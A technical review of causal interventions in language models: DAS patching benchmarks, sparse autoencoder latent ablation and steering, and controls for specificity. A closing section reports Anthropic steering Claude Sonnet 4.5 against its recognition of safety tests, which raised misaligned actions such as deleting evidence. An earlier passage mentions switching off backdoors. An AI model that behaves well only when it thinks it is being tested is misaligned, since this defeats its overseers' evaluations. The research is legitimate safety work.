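CausalGym is a benchmark that ranks methods for finding directions on 29 linguistic tasks. It scores each method by how far its patch shifts the log odds toward the source's answer, and DAS scores highest. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the published scores with those CausalGym reports for patching the whole state. The median DAS score was 2.1 to 3.1 times as high, depending on model size.

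They also found an error in the released code, which swaps the token positions of the base and the source. The error affects 19 of the 29 tasks. In the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Correcting the error on the 19 affected tasks brought the difference-in-means method and the probes up to about the level of whole-state patching, but DAS stayed above it.

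Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether DAS leads the benchmark because it finds better places to patch. They rebuilt the benchmark's results in six models and patched the whole state at the sites where DAS did best. DAS's advantage over whole-state patching at those sites accounted for its entire lead. The ranking therefore mostly reflects DAS's objective, which is to maximize the effect. CausalGym's own selectivity score, which subtracts a method's score on a task with arbitrary labels, supports this interpretation. On the median task, DAS was more selective than whole-state patching only in the two smallest of nine model sizes.

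This doesn't overturn all of CausalGym's results. One of its analyses traces how information about words such as "no" moves through Pythia-1B to license a later "ever", and patching whole states shows the same path.

The benchmarks RAVEL and MIB mostly count how often the patched model gives the expected answer. Such a count can hide an excess, because a patch gets no extra credit for pushing the logit difference further once the answer is right. At 322 of the 16,489 sites where DAS exceeded whole-state patching, both gave the right answer every time. (MIB's IOI task is an exception, scored by the squared distance between the network's logits and those of a causal model.)

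RAVEL also tests whether a patch changes one attribute and leaves others as they were, such as changing the language a model associates with a city but not the continent. Patching the whole state moves every attribute at once, and MIB reports that it fails completely on pairs that test this. Whole-state patching is therefore a suitable reference for the size of an effect when the patched model is expected to give the source's answer, but not for how well a subspace isolates an attribute.

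### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting three things with any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, with a confidence interval. Measure it both alone and as the effect the site adds when patched together with one other region of the layer, and use whichever is larger on the training pairs. This gives credit to a site that matters only in combination with another.
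2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed. The table shows the check for a DAS direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B, with effects given as multiples of the total effect. The first three rows come from a film review containing "sweet" and "cherished", and the last from a different sentence.

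| Site | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | DAS with attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 0.43 |

DAS alone makes "cherished" at layer 10 seem far more important than "sweet" at layer 2, but intervening on the whole state reverses the order. At "very", the learned direction has about half of the total effect, even though the network itself transmits almost nothing about sentiment there.

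The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't show whether the direction represents the concept. In the toy network, the illusory direction has the same effect as the whole state, so it passes with a ratio of 1. In the IOI task, the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than the whole state, even though there is independent evidence that the name movers read something close to that direction. A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't confirm that the direction is right, and a ratio above 1 is a reason to discount the excess but not to reject the direction.

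The check also has a narrower scope than the methods in this report. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested patches in base models, not instruction-tuned ones, and did not test adding or ablating a direction. Inside the network, their reference combines at most two regions of the sentence, so it can miss an effect that needs three. Their result that the parts add up to the whole applies to perpendicular subspaces, but the latents of a sparse autoencoder generally overlap.

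### States the model never reaches by itself

Even whole-state patching can put a network into an unnatural condition. Each patched vector comes from a real run, but later layers receive it alongside vectors from a different run. In one sentiment task, patching two words in Pythia-410M had about 120 per cent of the total effect, so mixing the two runs moved the output further than the source input did.

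Patching part of a vector can make the whole vector unlike those the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple proof. If a model's states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They also found that difference-in-means patches, SAE reconstructions and Boundless DAS produce such unnatural vectors in practice.

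A departure can be harmless. If it lies only in dimensions that later layers ignore, it doesn't affect a claim about the output, though it may affect a claim about the steps in between. It is a more serious problem when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave off. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose natural states are:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
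- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). One hidden unit adds the first two entries, subtracts the last two and outputs the result if it is positive. The result is zero or negative for all four natural states, so the unit is off for each of them. For the edited state the result is 0.5, and this unit alone makes the network answer "A". The two units that normally identify class A stay off. An experimenter who saw the expected answer could wrongly conclude that the edit had used the network's normal mechanism.

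The edit can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the network, a context signal below 1 never produces a third answer, C, on natural inputs. After the edit, any signal above 0.75 produces C. Testing the edit only with weaker signals would not reveal this, so Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting how far they move the states from natural ones.

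This example uses a difference in means, which was not trained to have a large effect, so avoiding an objective like cross-entropy is not enough to keep a model in its natural range. Limiting the size of the edit isn't enough either. A patch along one direction never moves the state further than patching the whole state does, but a patch found with DAS can still open a route through attention.

Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing how often the model gave the algorithm's answer. In simulated data, subspaces trained on the penalty alone also worked better on classes not used in training. However, bringing patched states closer to natural ones doesn't guarantee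 that hidden pathways stay inactive.

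## Intervening on sparse autoencoder latents

Like the units in the last few sections, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent has a direction, but it also has an encoder that computes how active it is at each token. Clamping a latent means replacing its activation with a chosen number, and ablating it means clamping it to zero.

### What clamping does to the state

The usual procedure, which Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, keeps the part of the state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it in three steps, where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the state h.

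1. Encode h and record the reconstruction error e = h − ĥ.
2. Replace the activation z of the chosen latent with α, and leave all other latents as they are.
3. Decode the edited activations and add e back.

The decoder computes a weighted sum, so replacing z with α changes the reconstruction by (α − z)w, where w is the latent's decoder direction. The result is

h′ = ĥ + (α − z)w + e = h + (α − z)w

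The other latents and the error cancel out, so clamping is the same as adding a multiple of w. The encoder affects the edit only through z, which determines when the edit acts and how large it is. An ablation adds −zw, so it does nothing at tokens where the latent is inactive, which is where clamping to a high value has the largest effect. Jørgensen and Hansen steer with values of α from 100 to 575. With α = 100, the edit adds 100w where the latent is inactive and 80w where its activation is 20. If α is much larger than the latent's usual activations, clamping hardly differs from adding a fixed vector.

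Some experiments leave out the reconstruction error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) run the model once on the full reconstruction ĥ and once on the reconstruction without a given latent, then compare the logits. The two states still differ by the latent's contribution, zw, but the later layers start from ĥ instead of the original activation h and may respond differently.

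### Ablating a latent or projecting out its direction

The earlier example state h = (2, 1, 3) has a coordinate of 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose this is the decoder direction of a latent with z = 0.5. Ablating the latent gives (1.7, 0.6, 3), which still has a coordinate of 1.5 along the direction. The remaining 1.5 comes from other latents whose directions overlap with this one, from the decoder's constant term and from the reconstruction error. Projecting out the direction, as before, leaves a coordinate of 0.

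The table gives the coordinate after each edit for three possible values of z, with h unchanged.

| Latent's activation z | After ablating the latent | After clamping it to 4 | After projecting out the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

In the last row, the latent contributes 3 and everything else contributes −1, so ablating the latent takes the coordinate past zero to −1. Clamping a latent to 4 doesn't set the coordinate to 4 in any of the rows.

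A behaviour that persists after a latent is ablated may still depend on that latent's direction, because the encoder can miss a concept that is present. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) tested this on synthetic data with known features. When an input combined several features, few unexpected latents became active, but some latents that responded to the features individually stayed off. Ablating one of these inactive latents would leave the combined input unchanged.

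### Why one latent may not be one concept

A concept can be split among several latents. For example, a small dictionary might have one latent for dogs, while a larger one has separate latents for pet dogs, sheepdogs and racing dogs, all pointing in nearly the same direction. Ablating the latent for pet dogs then removes the concept from some texts about dogs but not others.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) analyses an idealised split of one latent into new ones that share its direction exactly and divide its inputs among themselves. If a new latent carries a quarter of the original's energy (average squared activation), the cosine similarity between their directions is 1, but the similarity between their activations is only √¼ = 0.5. In general, two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions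 and always be active together.

In absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general one. Suppose a model represents "animal" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1), so text about a dog has the state (1, 1). One SAE might use two latents here, each with an activation of 1. Another might use a single "dog" latent with direction (0.71, 0.71) and activation 1.41, and use its "animal" latent only for other animals, such as cats and horses. Sparsity training favours the second solution because it needs one active latent instead of two. In the second SAE, ablating "animal" leaves the dog text at (1, 1) and ablating "dog" removes both concepts, so a researcher who trusted the labels would misread both results.

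The dictionary also depends on choices unrelated to the language model. Suvorikova and colleagues cite two studies of this. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found no canonical set of latents. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, and found that the SAEs learned different latents.

Suvorikova and colleagues compared latents from SAEs trained with different random seeds by when and how strongly they activate. Two latents from different SAEs for a tiny story-writing model both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On texts about families, the comparison assigned almost 99 per cent of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second's energy, so the second latent also covers something else.

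Weak latents matched worst between SAEs. In three larger models, the strongest latents together held half of the energy but accounted for 16 to 29 per cent of the mismatch, while the weakest held only a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28 to 40 per cent. A conclusion about a strongly active latent is therefore more likely to hold after retraining, although these comparisons didn't test whether ablating matched latents has the same effect.

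### Does an ablation carry over to another SAE?

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, ran that test in November 2026 on the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP instead of language models. Li trained five SAEs from different seeds in each of three settings, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and paired each latent with its match in each of the other four. Li matched latents one-to-one so that the paired decoder directions were as similar as possible overall.

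Let δ be the change in the encoder's output after ablating a latent, and δ′ the change after ablating its match. Summed over a set of held-out images, the error is

error = Σ|δ′ − δ|² / Σ|δ|²

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For instance, a matched ablation that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much barely passes.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Matched pairs that pass | Pairs with similar weights that pass | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs |
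|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 79% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 89% | 58% |

"Similar weights" means a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder directions, and no pair below that level passed. Dictionary size seems to matter a lot. In the setting Li used to develop the test, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 latents, 41 per cent of pairs passed, compared with 70 per cent with half as many latents. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random, so a lenient threshold does not explain the passes.

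Running the later layers for every ablation is expensive. A cheaper check compares what the two latents contribute at the layer where the SAE sits:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two latents' decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of their activations across tokens, and r is the overall size of the match's activations divided by that of the original's. The latent that carried a quarter of the original's energy in the idealised split has c = 1, ρ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, so its error is 0.75. Even c = ρ = 0.9 with r = 1 gives an error of 0.38, so two latents that are very similar by both measures can still fail.

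This check used the same threshold of 0.25 and wrongly predicted the outcome for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Some of its errors reflected real differences in the later layers. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement recurred on new images.

If one latent has no good match, a combination of latents might replace it. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE, but even in the best setting this raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) found a larger benefit when transferring an attribution graph, a map of how latents in one layer influence latents in another, between seeds. One-to-one matching scored 0.22 at rebuilding the graph, and letting each latent correspond to a few others scored 0.57. These results are compatible,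 since a combination can improve the graph overall without closely reproducing the effect of any single ablation. Li's SAEs were small, and the pass rates may be quite different for language models.

### The dispute over steering

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) challenged the idea that SAEs are good tools for steering. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models, taken from the automatic labels for SAE latents on the website Neuronpedia. Each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on each of concept presence, instruction following and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three.

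Jørgensen and Hansen, who used the same scoring, give an example of a fairly good result. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, the model correctly gave "Bonsoir" as the French for "good evening", then warned the user about excessive drinking. The response scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for a final score of 1.5.

The table gives averages over the four layers. It also includes detection, which measures how well each method recognises the concept in text.

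| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen by how well it detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
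| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Selecting latents by how well they detect a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. ReFT-r1 also steers by adding a multiple of one direction, and it scored more than three times as high as the latents, so their weak steering does not show that one direction is too small a unit of intervention. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels are partly responsible for the SAE results. Automatic labels often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

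Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up in May 2026 by labelling latents with the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent got the label "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and not in other posts. They dropped rare tags and latents with little direct influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and label for each site and layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the latents for several sites scored about as high as the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting.

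Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. They describe AxBench as having used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength for every concept, on a scale set by each latent's maximum activation. Separate tuning therefore can't explain much of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more carefully, trying 20 strengths instead of 14 and using 15 instructions instead of 5 to choose between them. But when they tested 100 random latents with the Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to those in AxBench. Clamping instead of adding should also make little difference, since the two edits are identical wherever the latent is inactive.

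That leaves the choice of latents and labels. The new labels may be easier, since prompting also scored higher with them. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, so "close to LoRA" compares results on different sets of concepts. Training LoRA on the Stack Exchange labels would allow a direct comparison. Easier labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because steering also came close to prompting on the concept rating when both used the new labels.

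The score also measures something different. AxBench samples concepts and tests whether an SAE can produce each one, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from all the latents and keep the most promising. Their result therefore shows that some latents steer well toward their labels, but not that an SAE has a good latent for whatever concept a user needs. They also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method. They regard steering with latents as "controlled damage" that is more useful for checking labels than for controlling a model in production.

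### Choosing latents by their effects

Researchers usually pick latents whose activations correlate with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared such scores with the measured effects of interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent with the highest discovery score barely changed this, although the edit was four times as large as the one for the latent ranked 23rd. Ablating the latter raised the probability to 0.403. (Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration.)

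A correlation can mislead because it describes only the states that natural inputs produce. Suppose two entries of the state are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect.

The gradient g of the output, computed in one backward pass through the model, gives a better estimate. For a clamp at one token, the predicted change is

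(α − z)(w·g)

and for several tokens the predictions add up. For ablations of single latents, this predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from linear probes. Part of that gap comes from the setup. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no change for latents that were active only earlier, and Guo and colleagues counted this as a wrong answer. But gradients also identified sets of latents with larger ablation effects on new prompts than correlations or probe weights did, in every model and task. The gradient is less useful for strong steering. At five times a latent's maximum activation, the predicted effect was off by more than half for most latents.

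The SAE's weights can also indicate, before any experiment, which latents are easier to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest strength at which adding a latent's direction raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents whose decoder directions had close neighbours tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was strongest (−0.55) in a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B and weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the measure did not rank the latents that responded to steering by the strength they needed. Even in Gemma, it explained almost none of the variation in the strength required, so it can help researchers decide which latents to try first but not what strength to use.

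The correlation likely arises because adding w also raises the state's coordinate along every direction that overlaps with w. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as well aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of other latents. A latent may therefore be easy to steer with because the edit affects a whole group of related directions, in which case the edit is not specific to that latent.

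A latent's effect can also change with the context. In Gemma-2-2B, Hoang and colleagues removed the same latent in many contexts and compared how the logits changed. Few latents changed the logits in a consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling facts, such as which country a city is in, had more structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Latents involved in copying or following a rule from the prompt had mostly scattered effects. This makes sense because a copying latent should promote whichever word the prompt gives it to copy. Such a latent can be important to the model and still be useless for steering toward any particular word.

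### Steering with sets of latents

If several latents share a concept, a researcher can edit them together. When the edit adds a fixed amount of each latent's decoder direction, the additions sum to a single steering vector, so the set of latents is only a way to construct that vector. The encoder affects the result only if the edit depends on the current activations, as in clamping or ablation.

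Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied vectors of this kind in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. They ranked latents by how differently each behaved on examples with and without the target behaviour. Adding more of the top-ranked latents helped at first, but the benefit then levelled off or reversed. Some sets that combined the top 50 with 50 random latents from the next 100 steered better than the top 100, so the ranking had missed useful latents.

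Splitting may be one reason, since one part of a split concept can rank high and another low. Liu and colleagues therefore added latents with directions similar to those of the top-ranked ones. Most gains were small. In Gemma, for example, the success rate for changing sentiment rose from 46.9 to 47.5 per cent with one ranking method and from 44.4 to 46.4 per cent with another. The largest gain, from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent, was in making Llama's text less toxic.

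Even without these additions, the sets of latents usually beat the ordinary difference in means, which reached 67.9 per cent on the same Llama task. AxBench found the opposite for single latents. Filtering a contrast through an SAE may therefore be useful even when no individual latent steers well.

### Ablating sets of latents

Hoang and colleagues ablated nine latents together in Gemma-2-2B. In their Word Content task, the prompt assigns labels to arbitrary groups of trigger words, and the model has to give the label for the group that appears in a new list of words. They kept only examples that the model answered correctly, so its accuracy started at 100 per cent. Ablating the nine latents reduced this to 18.4 per cent, while ablating matched random sets reduced it only to 93.6 per cent.

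The control shows that the damage depends on which latents are in the set, but not that each of the nine is necessary. The model might need either one of two latents, as with the two heads that could each signal a plural, and not use the other seven. Or a single latent might account for all the damage. With splitting, each latent might instead be necessary for only a few kinds of input.

A researcher can ablate each of the nine latents alone and record the results separately for different kinds of input. If no single ablation disrupts the behaviour but ablating all nine together does, the latents can replace one another. Restoring one latent at a time while the other eight stay ablated then shows which of them can bring the behaviour back alone.

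Ablating a selected set of latents can also have a specific but small effect. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) measured how often Llama-3.3-70B explicitly corrected itself while being steered. Ablating 26 latents associated with self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. Ablating random sets with similar activation frequencies and sizes gave 4.2 per cent. The selected latents therefore seem to contribute to self-correction, but nearly three-quarters of it remained after they were ablated.

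The number of latents selected for a task is weak evidence of how the model divides the task. For the Word Content task, Hoang and colleagues selected 9 latents in one type of SAE, 14 in another and 25 in a third, though all three SAEs had about 65,000 latents and were trained on the same layer. For the country a city is in, a different selection method yielded between 2,828 and 12,900 latents.

The standard tests are a poor guide to which SAEs are best for interventions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined two scores from the SAEBench benchmark suite that involve ablating sets of latents. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether the ablation damages a probe for one category more than probes for others, and Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether it removes a bias from a probe. With sets of 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which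 would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With sets of 50, rerunning Targeted Probe Perturbation on the same SAE with a new random seed typically changed the score by about a quarter of its value. The most reliable score Chanin found measures how well a few latents can classify text, but AxBench had already shown that latents can become much better at classification without becoming better at steering.

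## Testing whether an effect is specific to the chosen unit

Almost any strong edit changes what a model writes, so an effect is weak evidence about a unit unless a comparable change to another unit fails to produce it. Whole-state patching gives a reference for how large an effect at a given location can be, but it can't show how much the effect depends on a particular direction or latent. Testing that requires control interventions, and the result depends on which changes are treated as comparable.

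| Control | What it has in common with the real edit | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Size of the change | Any push of this size would do |
| Random latent, or random subspace of equal rank | Size, and a place among directions the model uses | Any push along such directions would do |
| Vector from unrelated contrast pairs | Size and method of construction | Any difference between two texts would do |
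| Any of these, matched by effect on the output distribution | Amount of disturbance | The real edit simply disturbs the model more |

### From random directions to unrelated pairs

Steering along a random direction is the easiest control to run, and it can reveal that an effect isn't specific to the chosen direction. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off) in 16 models. Steering along a probe direction worked no better than steering along random ones.

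Passing this test is weaker evidence of specificity, because a random direction, like the random planes in the rotation experiments, barely overlaps with anything of interest. In the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B's residual stream, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one has a standard deviation of about 0.014. Random directions can still have an effect, though. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the target category, social events, by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. The probe direction had a much larger effect, but comparing it only with the unsteered model would have misstated the size of that effect.

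A vector can also have a larger effect than random directions without controlling the intended concept. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) measured how much further steering shifts a model's preference between two answers than random vectors of equal length do. This advantage was 4.94 standard deviations with the original answer coding and zero with the coding reversed. Reversing the coding would have left the effect unchanged if the vector promoted only the concept, or flipped its sign if the vector promoted only a label, so the average of zero suggests a mixture.

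Random latents are a stricter control than random directions because the SAE learned their directions from the model's own activations. They should resemble the chosen latent in how often and how strongly they activate, as in the earlier ablation of self-correction latents. For a subspace, the equivalent control is random directions drawn from the leading principal components.

Neither control tests how the vector was built. To check whether a contrast vector's effect comes from confounds such as text length, a researcher can build vectors in the same way from pairs unrelated to the concept. Pairs for a rival concept provide a stricter control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) made this stricter comparison, and its title states the result.

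It can also help to split the contrast into parts. A reader who reran the experiment in *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* found that the original vector raised a model's power-seeking score from 19 to 33, while a random vector raised it to 24. A vector isolating who does the grading raised the score to 42, and one isolating the grading criterion lowered it to 13. The original vector had therefore passed the random control even though it apparently mixed two differences with opposite effects.

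### Equal length is not equal disturbance

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the disturbance. If p(t) is the probability of token t without the edit and q(t) its probability with the edit, then

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

It is zero when the edit leaves the probabilities alone.

Suppose a model gives two possible next words a probability of 50 per cent each after a neutral prompt. A step of length 1 along direction A changes their logit difference by 0.2, and the same step along B changes it by 2. The probabilities become 55 and 45 per cent after the first step, and 88 and 12 per cent after the second. The KL divergences are 0.005 and 0.43, so the second is 87 times as large as the first.

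Suppose that a step along direction A raises the score for the target behaviour by 0.3 per unit of length, and a step along direction B raises it by 1. B is more than three times as effective when the steps have equal length. However, reaching a KL of 0.1 takes a step of 4.5 along A and only 0.45 along B. These steps raise the score by 1.36 and 0.45, so A is three times as effective when both cause the same disturbance, as measured by KL.

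For small edits there is a general formula. If v is the direction and c the length of the step,

KL ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. Matching length fixes c but leaves vᵀFv free. Researchers measure the KL on neutral prompts, because on prompts about the target behaviour a good vector is supposed to change the output.

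Some steering passes this test easily. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared contrastive activation addition with three kinds of control at 109 combinations of settings: vectors of equal length, vectors from pairs with shuffled labels, and vectors with equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts. The real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.124 on the study's scale, while the effects of all three kinds of control stayed near zero. The study used only 20 control directions of each kind for each combination, enough to compare averages but not to estimate how often a control would do as well by chance.

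### SteerCheck

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a more demanding audit, comparing 960 control directions with a difference-in-means vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users who are wrong. They scaled each direction until its KL divergence on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at its effect on the behaviour. The real vector shifted the logit difference between the two answers by an average of 4.23 over 128 test items.

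| Control directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of average effect | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls with cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The sign-randomised directions come from the same contrast pairs as the real vector, but with each pair's difference reversed at random before averaging.

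To pass the full gate, a vector has to beat each kind of control on both its average effect and the seventh-smallest of its 128 effects, at a 1 per cent significance level corrected for multiple comparisons. The second measure guards against a vector that works on average but backfires on many inputs. The anti-sycophancy vector passed on average effect against the first two kinds of control and narrowly failed against the third (p = 0.016). It failed against all three on the second measure, since its seventh-smallest effect was −1.5. Luo and colleagues conclude that they failed to establish specificity, but they don't treat the result as evidence against it, because they don't know how often a good vector would pass on the second measure.

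Another, less damaging explanation for the narrow failure is that the sign-randomised directions were too similar to the real vector. If every pair differed by the same vector, reversing signs at random and rescaling the average would always give that vector or its opposite. In Qwen, the four sign-randomised directions that beat the real vector had cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Adding more pairs doesn't necessarily reduce this overlap, which depends on how much of a typical pair's difference lies along the average. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the cosine similarities along with the p-value. The same advice makes sense for vectors from supposedly unrelated pairs.

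Across all 960 directions, the effect depended only loosely on the exact vector. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73 per cent of its effect, and those at about 0.5 had 85 per cent. Random directions averaged 26.5 per cent. A random direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so that share probably comes from disturbing the model in any direction. Steering in exactly the opposite direction to the real vector changed the logit difference by −3.90, so the real vector does more than disturb the model. The evidence supports a claim about a broad range of directions similar to the real vector, but not about that exact vector.

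A vector for continuing English text in French passed the whole gate in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and one for less toxic text passed only in DeepSeek. All three results depend on the assumption that the sign of each pair is arbitrary, and none held in a check that allowed for a slight departure from that assumption.

### Why one model passed in open generation

Luo and colleagues also tested the anti-sycophancy vectors on 64 science facts, using one prompt where the user is wrong and one where the user is right for each fact. When they scored fixed answers, steering improved the results for prompts where the user was wrong, in both models and under both scoring methods. In three of these four cases, it also worsened the results for prompts where the user was right. The effect looks more like a tendency to contradict the user than a tendency to favor the facts. The contrast pairs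 may be partly responsible, because the desired answer always began with "No" and the other with "Yes".

In the open-generation test, the models wrote their own answers and three people rated them. To pass, steering had to increase the share of correct facts given to users who were wrong, without reducing the share given to users who were right by 10 percentage points or more. Both results had to hold with 99 per cent confidence.

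| Model | Change when the user is wrong (lower bound) | Change when the user is right (lower bound) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.6 points (−9.4) | 0.0 points (0.0) | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +17.2 points (+4.7) | +3.1 points (−6.3) | Pass |

On the 64 facts, steering gave Qwen one more correct answer when the user was wrong, and DeepSeek eleven more. It failed on Qwen because it barely changed what the model wrote, not because it did harm. Yet Qwen had the only fixed-answer result in which steering helped when the user was wrong without hurting when the user was right. A shift in the score of a prepared answer therefore did not predict what the model would write.

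DeepSeek's pass isn't evidence of specificity either, because this test compared steered answers only with unsteered ones. An automatic judge also rated answers under the control directions, and it gave DeepSeek's steered answers a lower overall quality score (0.86) than the typical control (0.89 to 0.91). But the judge agreed too poorly with the human raters for these scores to establish whether the effect is specific. Nearly all of the answers also hit the 64-token limit, so longer answers might give a different result.

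### Steering against the awareness of being tested

These controls matter most when a developer uses steering as evidence that a model is safe. A model that recognises a safety test might behave well only for that reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an attempt to check for this by using steering to suppress the recognition. The main test had 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting evidence against the model. Without steering, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses mentioned that it might be in a test, and the model never took a misaligned action.

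Anthropic steered against two kinds of unit at every token position:

- **Ten SAE latents**, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of them had become more active on misalignment tests during training.
- **Four contrast vectors**, each from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

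All fourteen vectors made the model mention testing less often. Many left the rate of misaligned actions at zero, most of the rest raised it to between 1 and 5 per cent, and the strongest raised it to 8 or 9 per cent. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research and none in a test about financial crimes. Steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

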